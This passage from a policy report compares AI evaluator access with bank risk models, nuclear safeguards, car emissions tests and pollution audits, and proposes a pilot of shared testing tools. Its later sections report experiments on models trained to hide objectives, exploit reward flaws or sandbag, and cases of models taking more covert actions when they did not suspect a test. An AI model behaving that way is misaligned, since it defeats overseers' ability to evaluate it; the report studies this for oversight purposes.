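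All 45 banks were subject to the use test, so it evidently wasn't enough to keep their estimates accurate. The study can't show whether the estimates would have been even worse without the test, because every bank that used its own models had to pass it. One result suggests that internal use did some good. The models that determined capital were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, although they underestimated the overall level of risk. Their better predictions may be partly because supervisors approved the best models first. One would also expect this pattern if banks used their models mainly to rank borrowers. A ranking is just as useful when every estimate is a quarter too low, so loan officers would have little reason to object to the error.

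AI developers could easily have the same problem. Staff who use a test harness to compare this week's checkpoint with last week's need it to rank the two correctly. If a short time limit cuts every score by 40%, the ranking stays the same, and nobody may bother to fix the limit. But the company's safety policy depends on the score itself, which would be far too low. Staff who rely on a tool will probably keep the features they need working, but a regulator would have to check the rest.

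The interest rates also suggest a way to check a company's official numbers by comparing them with its behaviour. If a developer reports that a model is poor at hacking but won't give it access to the company's own production systems, a regulator should ask why. German supervisors couldn't make the equivalent comparison because they didn't see the interest rates on individual loans.

### Banks that were short of capital

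American data show the same pattern. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied 15 large banks that held shares of the same loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower at the same time. At the extremes, estimates of the chance of default differed by one percentage point, enough to change the figure used to calculate capital for a typical loan by 33%.

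Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times and still found a link between less capital and lower risk estimates. The link therefore doesn't seem to arise simply because banks that are relaxed about risk hold less capital and also make lower estimates. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates from banks with little capital also explained loan interest rates less well, which suggests that those banks left out information they had.

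Banks also use their own models to estimate how much they could lose by trading. A common measure is the daily loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should exceed its estimate 0.63 times a quarter on average. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013 and found an average of 0.54, slightly below the expected rate. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized change), it exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times in the next quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate estimates.

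Supervisors did check these estimates and penalise bad ones. A bank whose losses exceeded its estimate five or more times in a year faced closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. In the next quarter, losses exceeded estimates almost five times as often at banks just over that threshold as at banks just below it. Begley and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because a bank already over the threshold has less to lose from exceeding its estimate again. Banks with worse models would also be more likely to cross the threshold, but the researchers argue that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at exactly that point.

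Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks checked their models by comparing predicted trading losses with results that included fees and commissions. That income can hide trading losses, so a faulty model could pass the check.

An AI developer is under similar pressure when a model scores close to the company's safety threshold shortly before release. The developer may also not learn for months, or ever, that its tests missed something the model can do, whereas a bank knows by the evening whether it has lost more than its trading model predicted. Relying on a test should therefore do less to keep the test accurate in AI than in banking, where such reliance wasn't enough.

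### A limit on what the models can save

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed reforms that gave banks less discretion. They set minimum values for some estimates, specified more closely how banks must make them, and introduced an output floor. The floor prevents a bank's own models from reducing its total capital requirement below 72.5% of the result of a standard method that is the same for every bank. If the standard method calls for €100 million, the bank's models can't bring the requirement below €72.5 million. The committee had also proposed to stop banks from using their own models for some loans, because it had concluded that not all credit risks could be "modelled sufficiently reliably", according to Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB*.

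The AI counterpart would be a simple test that every developer runs in the same way. A developer could use its own, more sophisticated tests to justify adding safeguards, but could use them to remove only some of the safeguards required under the common test. Such a floor would limit the damage from a biased tool without anyone having to prove the bias.

A common test has the disadvantage of being crude. Critics of the 1988 standard complained that it encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans in each category, because those loans paid more interest and required no more capital. AI developers could similarly learn to game a common test. Behn and colleagues still favour simpler rules. They doubt that having supervisors build the risk models would help, because banks would adapt to those too.

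### Shared instruments in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Each plant's operator declares how much material it has, and the agency's inspectors measure some of it themselves. Modern plants are so automated that measuring it can require expensive instruments installed deep inside them. The agency therefore shares some instruments, known as joint-use equipment, with operators.

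*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) lists the advantages and drawbacks of sharing equipment. Sharing saves money, exposes inspectors to less radiation, and may produce data that the agency couldn't get with its own equipment. But an operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs, and can see its readings, will find it easier to deceive inspectors. Outsiders may also doubt that the agency's conclusions are independent.

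The agency deals with this by treating the operator as a possible adversary with the resources of a national government. In *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008) describe the main precautions:

- Before the agency accepts an instrument, experts look for ways to tamper with it.
- The sensors, cables and electronics sit inside sealed enclosures that show any attempt to open them.
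- The operator can't touch the instrument unless an inspector is present, and the agency must approve every software change.
- The equipment adds a cryptographic signature to each reading, so that nobody can alter the reading later without the agency noticing.
- The agency may hold back readings until the operator has declared how much material it has.

The last precaution is needed because every instrument makes small errors. Suppose a container holds 100 kilograms of uranium and the shared instrument reads 99. An operator that saw this reading before declaring the amount could declare 99 kilograms and secretly remove one. AI developers could likewise commit to an official score before seeing the evaluator's results, so that they couldn't choose the version of their score that best matched those results.

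A shared AI testing interface could also sign each result, along with the exact versions of the model and harness that produced it. Without such protection, Tolk and Zendel write, the only valid answer to whether anyone has tampered with the agency's data is "I don't know". Including the protection from the start is much cheaper than adding it later. At one plant, the designers left long cables unprotected, and the plant later had to install several hundred metres of special conduit around them.

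These precautions make shared equipment less convenient for the operator, who may have to wait for an inspector before repairing it. Tolk and colleagues advise that sharing may not be appropriate if delayed data would cause the operator serious problems. An AI developer might change its testing software several times a week, and if an outside body had to approve every change, staff would have good reason to build a private tool. With a signed record of changes, evaluators could inspect each change and undo it in their own runs. This would protect evaluators less than a seal does but would let staff keep working.

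### When both tests miss the same problem

Authentication can show that nobody altered a reading, but the instrument may still be wrong. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes random error, which shrinks when inspectors average many measurements, from systematic error, which averaging does not reduce. If a scale always reads two kilograms too low, an inspector who uses it will get the same error.

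This is a serious objection to shared AI tests. Suppose a test misses 20% of models' dangerous abilities. If the developer and the evaluator use independent tests, 4% of those abilities (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. If they use the same test, up to 20% can.

Two tests are rarely fully independent. The correlation ρ measures how strongly their failures go together, from 0 for independent tests to 1 for tests that always fail together. If each test misses 20% of problems, the chance that both miss a given problem is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, which is 12% at ρ = 0.5. When evaluators write their own tests but have read the same research as the developer's staff and make the same assumptions, ρ may well be somewhere near 0.5.

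Shared faults also affect how reassuring a clean test result should be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that each test misses the ability 20% of the time but never raises a false alarm. After one test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 17%. If a second, independent test also finds nothing, it falls to about 4%. But if the second test only runs the same faulty tool again, the chance stays at about 17%, even though the public has now heard that an outside evaluator confirmed the result.

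The best reply is to let evaluators add their own tests to the shared interface. The interface would supply the model, the computing power and the logs, and the evaluator would decide what to ask the model and how to score it. A bad time limit in the developer's test then wouldn't affect the evaluator's test. The IAEA made a similar compromise in 1992 with Euratom, the European nuclear authority, when they agreed to use common equipment and coordinate their inspections but the IAEA kept the ability to verify independently.

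Faults in the interface could still distort evaluators' own tests, for example if it cut off long answers or supplied the wrong checkpoint. Nuclear inspectors can estimate an instrument's systematic error by measuring standards, which are samples whose contents they already know. Evaluators could check the interface the same way, using a model they know well. If the model solves 60 of 100 practice tasks on the evaluator's own computers but only 35 through the shared interface, the interface is faulty.

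The objection is therefore a strong argument against limiting evaluators to the developer's tests, but a weaker one against sharing the interface. Evaluators would still want to rerun the official test exactly, because they can more easily explain a different result from their own test once they know the developer reported its result correctly.

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Accurate tests by both the developer and the evaluator can still mislead if the tested system differs from the one people use. European regulators had this problem with cars.

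For many years, car makers measured a new model's carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds that regulators had last revised in the 1990s. Everyone used the same procedure, so the results were easy to compare and repeat. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with fuel use in everyday driving for about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. In 2001 cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test. By 2017 the gap was 39%, though it had stopped growing after 2015.

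Over the same period, the average official figure for new cars fell 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding the gap to each figure gives roughly 184 and 165 grams on the road, a fall of only about 10%. On this rough calculation, two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

The timing suggests that incentives mattered. In 2009 the European Union replaced voluntary targets with binding ones and penalties. Official emissions then fell by about 3% a year instead of 1%, and the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, according to the ICCT (2016), the research group behind the comparison. Tietge and colleagues also report that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, when engineers have the most freedom to suit a car to the test. Driving style and traffic also affect fuel use, but they could explain this much growth only if they had steadily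 worsened. The drivers who recorded their fuel use may have been atypical, but this would distort the trend only if they became less typical over time.

The gap grew much less in the United States, where the fuel figures given to buyers are very accurate on average, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. Testing cars in laboratories therefore does not have to produce a large gap.

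In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, and may behave better during them even if nobody programmed them to.

Since 2017, new types of car sold in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads, with portable equipment that measures nitrogen oxides and particles. For carbon dioxide, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and required new cars to carry meters that record how much fuel they use. Tietge and colleagues expected the new laboratory test to narrow the gap but not to close it on its own, and they recommended using the meters to collect official figures from the road.

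Requiring developers and evaluators to use the same tools wouldn't prevent a gap like this in AI. Both could run the same test on the same checkpoint and get the same reassuring score, while customers used the model with better tools, more time and different instructions. The rule would also need to require official tests of the model as the company deploys it, in addition to tests of the stripped-down versions that testers need for other purposes.

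Monitoring records could help check AI tests against real use, as the fuel meters do for cars. If a test predicts that an AI agent will try to get round a restriction once in 10,000 tasks, and the company's monitors catch it doing so once in 1,000, the test is unrealistic and someone should find out why. This comparison works best for misbehaviour that is fairly common and not too harmful. Evaluators shouldn't wait for real-world data to learn whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so they have to make tests for such dangers as realistic as they safely can.

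## Controlled experiments on auditor access and auditor independence

Better tools can help an outside evaluator find a problem with an AI model, but the public learns about it only if the evaluator reports it. A same-tools rule would not determine who chooses and pays the evaluator. The best experimental evidence on reporting comes from pollution auditors in India. Most of the experimental evidence on finding problems comes from studies in which researchers hid faults in AI models and counted how many the testers found.

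### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

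In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned half of the plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. They then removed plants from both groups that turned out not to need an audit, which left 473.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
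|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | None until late in the second year, and then without warning the auditors | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
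| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

The re-checks used the same methods as the audits, and under the new system half took place within ten days of the auditor's visit. Both figures in the last row come from re-checks late in the second year.

The false reports clustered just under the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the usual system reported 7% of readings as above the limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. A reading in that range lets the plant pass without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced this clustering but didn't eliminate it.

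Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining that system. Better instruments don't explain it either, since auditors used the same standard methods in both groups. But the higher fee covered the cost of taking measurements, so the new system may have got some auditors to measure pollution as well as report it honestly.

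About six months after the last audits, the researchers commissioned pollution measurements at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Some of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

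The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to be punished. An AI developer would similarly have little reason to respond to an evaluator's findings if neither a regulator nor its own safety policy attached consequences to them.

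### What the trial cannot separate

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks together, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues thought some would do little alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could simply pocket the higher fee. Without random assignment, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency to attract future clients.

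Only the bonus for accuracy started at a different time, in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

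A same-tools rule contains none of these measures, so a developer could still replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The scale runs from a company reviewing itself to an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and that someone else appoints and pays. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between, because the audited company pays.

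False reporting is probably much rarer among AI evaluators than it was in Gujarat, where 42 firms took part in the first year and many competed on price. AI evaluators are few and depend on their reputation for rigour. But the trial shows that good measuring equipment isn't enough when the auditor's income depends on the result.

A shared testing interface could make re-checks cheaper. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so a second evaluator could rerun a disputed test on it months later, whereas someone re-checking a plant's pollution has to get there quickly because the pollution changes from day to day.

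### One hidden objective and four teams

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect evaluators with deeper access to miss fewer dangers. The best-known experiment on this question is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

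*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could use the model only through an API did not.

This result supports deeper access, but it comes from a single model, and only one team was limited to an API. That team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. This matters for a same-tools rule because an interface that lets evaluators run and examine a model doesn't necessarily let them see its training data.

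### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

An AI agent took the place of the human teams. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

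With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three are black-box tools that use a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation and collect the answers. White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to investigate, but they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

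An ordinary chat window isn't enough for the best tools, which depended on sending many queries and controlling the format of the model's input. A developer could promise "black-box access" without providing either of these. Under a same-tools rule, an evaluator would have both whenever the developer's own testers did.

The agent also didn't always use its tools well. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered one of the simpler tools, the agent never tried it. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on false leads. Human evaluators may be better at choosing tools, but they too would need documentation and time to practise.

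Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a tool that does require deep access. They trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. To do this, they first trained hundreds of other versions of the model with known behaviours. With the add-on, the agent succeeded 59% of the time on the same 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the add-on's advantage may be very small.

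The add-on was more useful on a replica of the model with the hidden objective. It revealed 16 of the replica's 52 known behaviours, including one learned without direct training. Questioning the replica without the add-on revealed only two. But the replica never stated the objective that connected the behaviours, so an evaluator would still have to work it out.

Another method that requires permission to train the model looks promising. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that further training on a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour even when the tester doesn't know what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared this method with the others.

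### More access for the same team

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, meaning performing worse on a test than they could. The UK AI Security Institute gave the team deeper access partway through.

The team first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal signals, and classified one of the five correctly. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average. Deeper access may have helped a little, but the extra time and the team's growing familiarity with the models may have too. Taylor and colleagues say one team and five models are too few to estimate how often such methods would succeed.

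Researchers planted the faults in all of these experiments, and they disagree about which way this biases the results. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training on a single behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of the model. Taylor and colleagues warn that theirs may be harder to find than accidental ones, because an opposing team designed them to fool the testers. Testers in a planted-fault experiment also know there is probably something to find, whereas a real evaluator doesn't and may stop looking too early.

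### When access matters

Goyal and colleagues varied three things an auditor might ask for: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. They trained an automatic detector for every combination and measured how well each one did on three tasks.

Deeper access mattered least for estimating whether a model gives two groups of people different results on average. In 1,650 small models built for this task, more queries reduced the error by up to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by no more than 0.03. That difference between groups depends only on the model's outputs, so collecting more of them helps more than examining the model's internals.

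Access mattered much more for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's answer to one question with its answer to another. The researchers scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small models, a detector with access only to the final predictions scored 0.5 no matter how many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score, before it became a yes or no, added 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers added about 0.11 more.

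This task is closest to the concern behind a same-tools rule because it involves a developer that manipulates what the evaluator sees. An interface that signed each result, as nuclear inspectors' instruments do, would protect against this more directly than a detector would.

The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. Detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 sample replies and no access to the models' internals. They scored 0.92 with only 100 replies and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and that layer. Further layers added almost nothing on average, so an evaluator might get most of the benefit from fairly limited white-box access. But detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues also found that deeper access sometimes made detectors worse on new kinds of lies, probably because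 they had adapted too closely to their training examples.

Evaluators can find flaws in a model without seeing inside it if the model is simple enough. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, asked GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, 24 of which had a planted flaw, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. The auditor could only enter patients' details and read the predictions, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But these models take just 25 inputs, while a language model accepts almost any text, so an evaluator can't explore it nearly as thoroughly from outside.

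The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Liu and Yang didn't test auditors with deeper access to the flawed models, so they couldn't determine whether seeing the internals would have reduced the errors.

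Extra information can also change what a test measures. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors extra material for testing two other AI models, and ran about 20 audits for each combination. Records of a model's past behaviour raised its score for cheating on coding tasks, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. But a short description of a related test, with no records, raised the score by most of the same amount. Giving the auditors a real piece of software lowered the score in some cases, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested.

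Two evaluators could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model because they set up the test differently. This is another reason to let evaluators rerun the developer's own test before changing it.

### A pilot of the rule itself

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that assigns some developers to use the same testing tools as outside evaluators and leaves others to grant access on request. In the existing experiments on AI models, researchers give testers working tools and see what they find. These experiments can't show whether a same-tools rule would lead developers to keep the tools working, which is the argument for the rule.

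There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, but a pilot could randomise tests within each company. Suppose four developers each enter 12 safety tests for each of their next two models. For the first model, a lottery moves half of each company's tests to an interface that staff and evaluators share. The other half stay on the company's own tools, which evaluators can access on request. The two halves swap for the second model. Staff would have to use the shared interface for the tests assigned to it, because otherwise the pilot would only measure the effect of giving evaluators the same access as staff.

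This gives 96 cases, each a single test on one model. An independent team could plant two faults in each case, such as a time limit that is too short or a missing log, for 192 faults in all. If evaluators found 40% of the faults under access on request and 60% on the shared interface, the pilot would need about 95 faults per arrangement, or 190 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So 192 is barely enough, and too few if evaluators who find one fault in a case tend to find the other too. The team would have to remove every planted fault and rerun the affected tests before anyone used the results to decide on a release.

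A second lottery could separate the effects of access from those of independence. Under each arrangement, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator in half of the cases, while a common fund would assign one and pay a fixed fee in the rest. Independent experts would re-check a random 20% of the reports in every group, so that re-checks couldn't explain any difference between groups. The pilot should also record whether an evaluator's AI agents run on the developer's own model, since *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats such shared components as a separate threat to independence.

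| Outcome | Measure | Result that would weaken the case for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | Share of planted faults that evaluators identify | Little or no improvement on the shared interface |
| Repairs | Time until a broken tool works again for evaluators | Repairs are no faster when staff need the tool too |
| Reporting | Share of the faults evaluators found that appear in their reports | Reports omit as much as under access on request |
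| False alarms | Share of reported problems that fail a re-check | More false alarms, with few extra real findings |
| Internal testing | Faults that the developer's own staff find, and tests they complete | Staff test less well on the shared interface |
| Parallel tools | Computing time that staff spend on similar tests elsewhere | Staff do most of their real testing on private tools |
| Costs | Staff hours, launch delays and security incidents | Costs outweigh the extra problems found |

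Repair time is the most direct test of whether the rule works without outside enforcement. A larger pilot could include a third group of tests in which evaluators get the staff's tool but the staff are free to switch to another. If repairs take two days in that group and four hours when staff must use the same tool as evaluators, the difference probably comes from the staff's own need for the tool.

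The pilot would probably overstate the rule's benefits, because the developers that volunteer are likely to be those with the least to fear from evaluators, and they would know that researchers were watching. It could also understate the benefits, because an engineer who fixes a fault in the shared interface may fix it in the private tools too, which would make the two arrangements look more alike.

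Researchers could first run a cheaper version in a laboratory, with perhaps 60 teams of engineers acting as developers. Each team would maintain testing software for an open-weight model, earn a bonus for launching on time and lose money when evaluators published a fault. The researchers could then raise the loss for randomly chosen teams and see whether those teams were more likely to secretly build a private tool, as the economic model predicts. The teams would have far less at stake than a real company, but no real developer would agree to have its losses set at random.

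## Evaluators' experience of access on request

Nobody has run such a pilot, so the evidence on what developers grant when they can choose comes from individual cases. METR has published most of these, often stating what the company provided and who had to approve the text. The accounts show how good voluntary access can be, but they are weaker evidence of how good it usually is, because an evaluator that gets no access has no test to write up.

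### Before 2025

METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in 2023, before their release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* then lists no evaluations for almost 17 months, until a report on GPT-4o in August 2024. OpenAI had released that model in May.

Google gave outside groups a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. The access was black-box, but the groups could turn the safety filters off. The terms of outside testing were generally unclear. For example, British government statements suggested that companies had agreed to let the UK institute test models before release, but they hadn't said publicly what they had promised.

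### A week before the launch

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had outsiders test new models before release, but the evaluators often had little time. METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model came out, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR's GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*. Outside evaluators had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

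Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo Research was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Evaluators can investigate that possibility if they have enough time, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or rerun ones that failed.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives an example of a proper check from a joint project with OpenAI. When Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning to remove its remarks about being tested, the rate at which the model took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, so it would have seen only the lower figure.

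Reading the reasoning also helps only when the model writes down that it suspects a test. Anthropic's own staff examined the internal signals of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with only 0.8% for suspicion the model mentioned. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access parity unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Parity would have helped with both problems, provided the evaluators also had time to use the access.

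### Taking the developer's word

Evaluators have filled some of the gaps with written assurances. In August 2025, OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5's reasoning and completed a new "assurance checklist", in which a developer confirms things the evaluator can't see. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

OpenAI gave similar assurances that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It said it had told METR about any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Under a same-tools rule, METR could have at least partly checked the first statement by looking at the tools OpenAI's official testers used.

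The same evaluation shows how an interface can affect a test even when nobody intends it to. OpenAI's API had no setting for requesting several answers at once, so METR's testing software used more tokens (short chunks of text) per step. METR compensated by raising the model's allowance to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had ever used. It also tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which seemed to do considerably worse on METR's tasks than METR's own software, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a somewhat different kind of work. The developer's harness may therefore not be the better one, which is another reason to let evaluators use their own.

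OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators must submit their publications for written approval, and anything they produce with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. The definition of an unreleased model includes individual versions and snapshots. Results from the finished model become easier to publish once OpenAI releases it, but OpenAI doesn't normally release early checkpoints or helpful-only versions, so the deeper an evaluator's access, the more of its findings stay under the company's control. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model is probably obsolete.

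OpenAI seems to have used this power lightly. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI six days before the launch. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. This is reassuring about that report, but METR had found that GPT-5 posed little risk of the kind it looked for, so OpenAI had no strong reason to suppress the finding.

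### Reviewing Anthropic's own argument

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote its own case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe, and asked METR to look for flaws in it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might impose later. The review took about ten weeks, with no launch date approaching because both models were already in public use.

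METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the evidence METR received. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its teams, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomous Opus 4 was. It also completed an assurance checklist and answered follow-up questions.

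One of those questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on what the models wrote in their reasoning. This mattered because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, leaving monitors less to find. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have meant to mislead METR; the company hadn't known the answer. A checklist without follow-up questions would have recorded the wrong one.

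METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what individual employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

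METR agreed that the risk was very low but had reservations about how well Anthropic could rule out a model that hid its aims. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and changed nothing. But METR said it had relied on Anthropic to answer many questions in good faith, and warned that its current practices would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk arguments in the first half of 2026. In March it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. In May it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the sample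 was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR still accepted the conclusion in May because its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating a major field supported it. In March, too, it had drawn some of its confidence from the weeks Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have had this evidence from public use and, according to METR's account of the May review, would probably have had to disagree with Anthropic.

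The May review is the clearest case of an evaluator publicly faulting a company that gives it access. Anthropic didn't end METR's access afterwards. In September METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that it had done before the model's release. This is some evidence that a developer can tolerate criticism, but METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning while endorsing its conclusion. No published case shows what a developer does when an evaluator declares an upcoming model too dangerous to release.

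### Four companies and a silent exit

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed companies instead of single models, and no release date depended on the outcome. The assessment covered the month from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published its findings in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The process had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, with the reasoning visible. It also answered a questionnaire and shared other non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
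2. METR prepared a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

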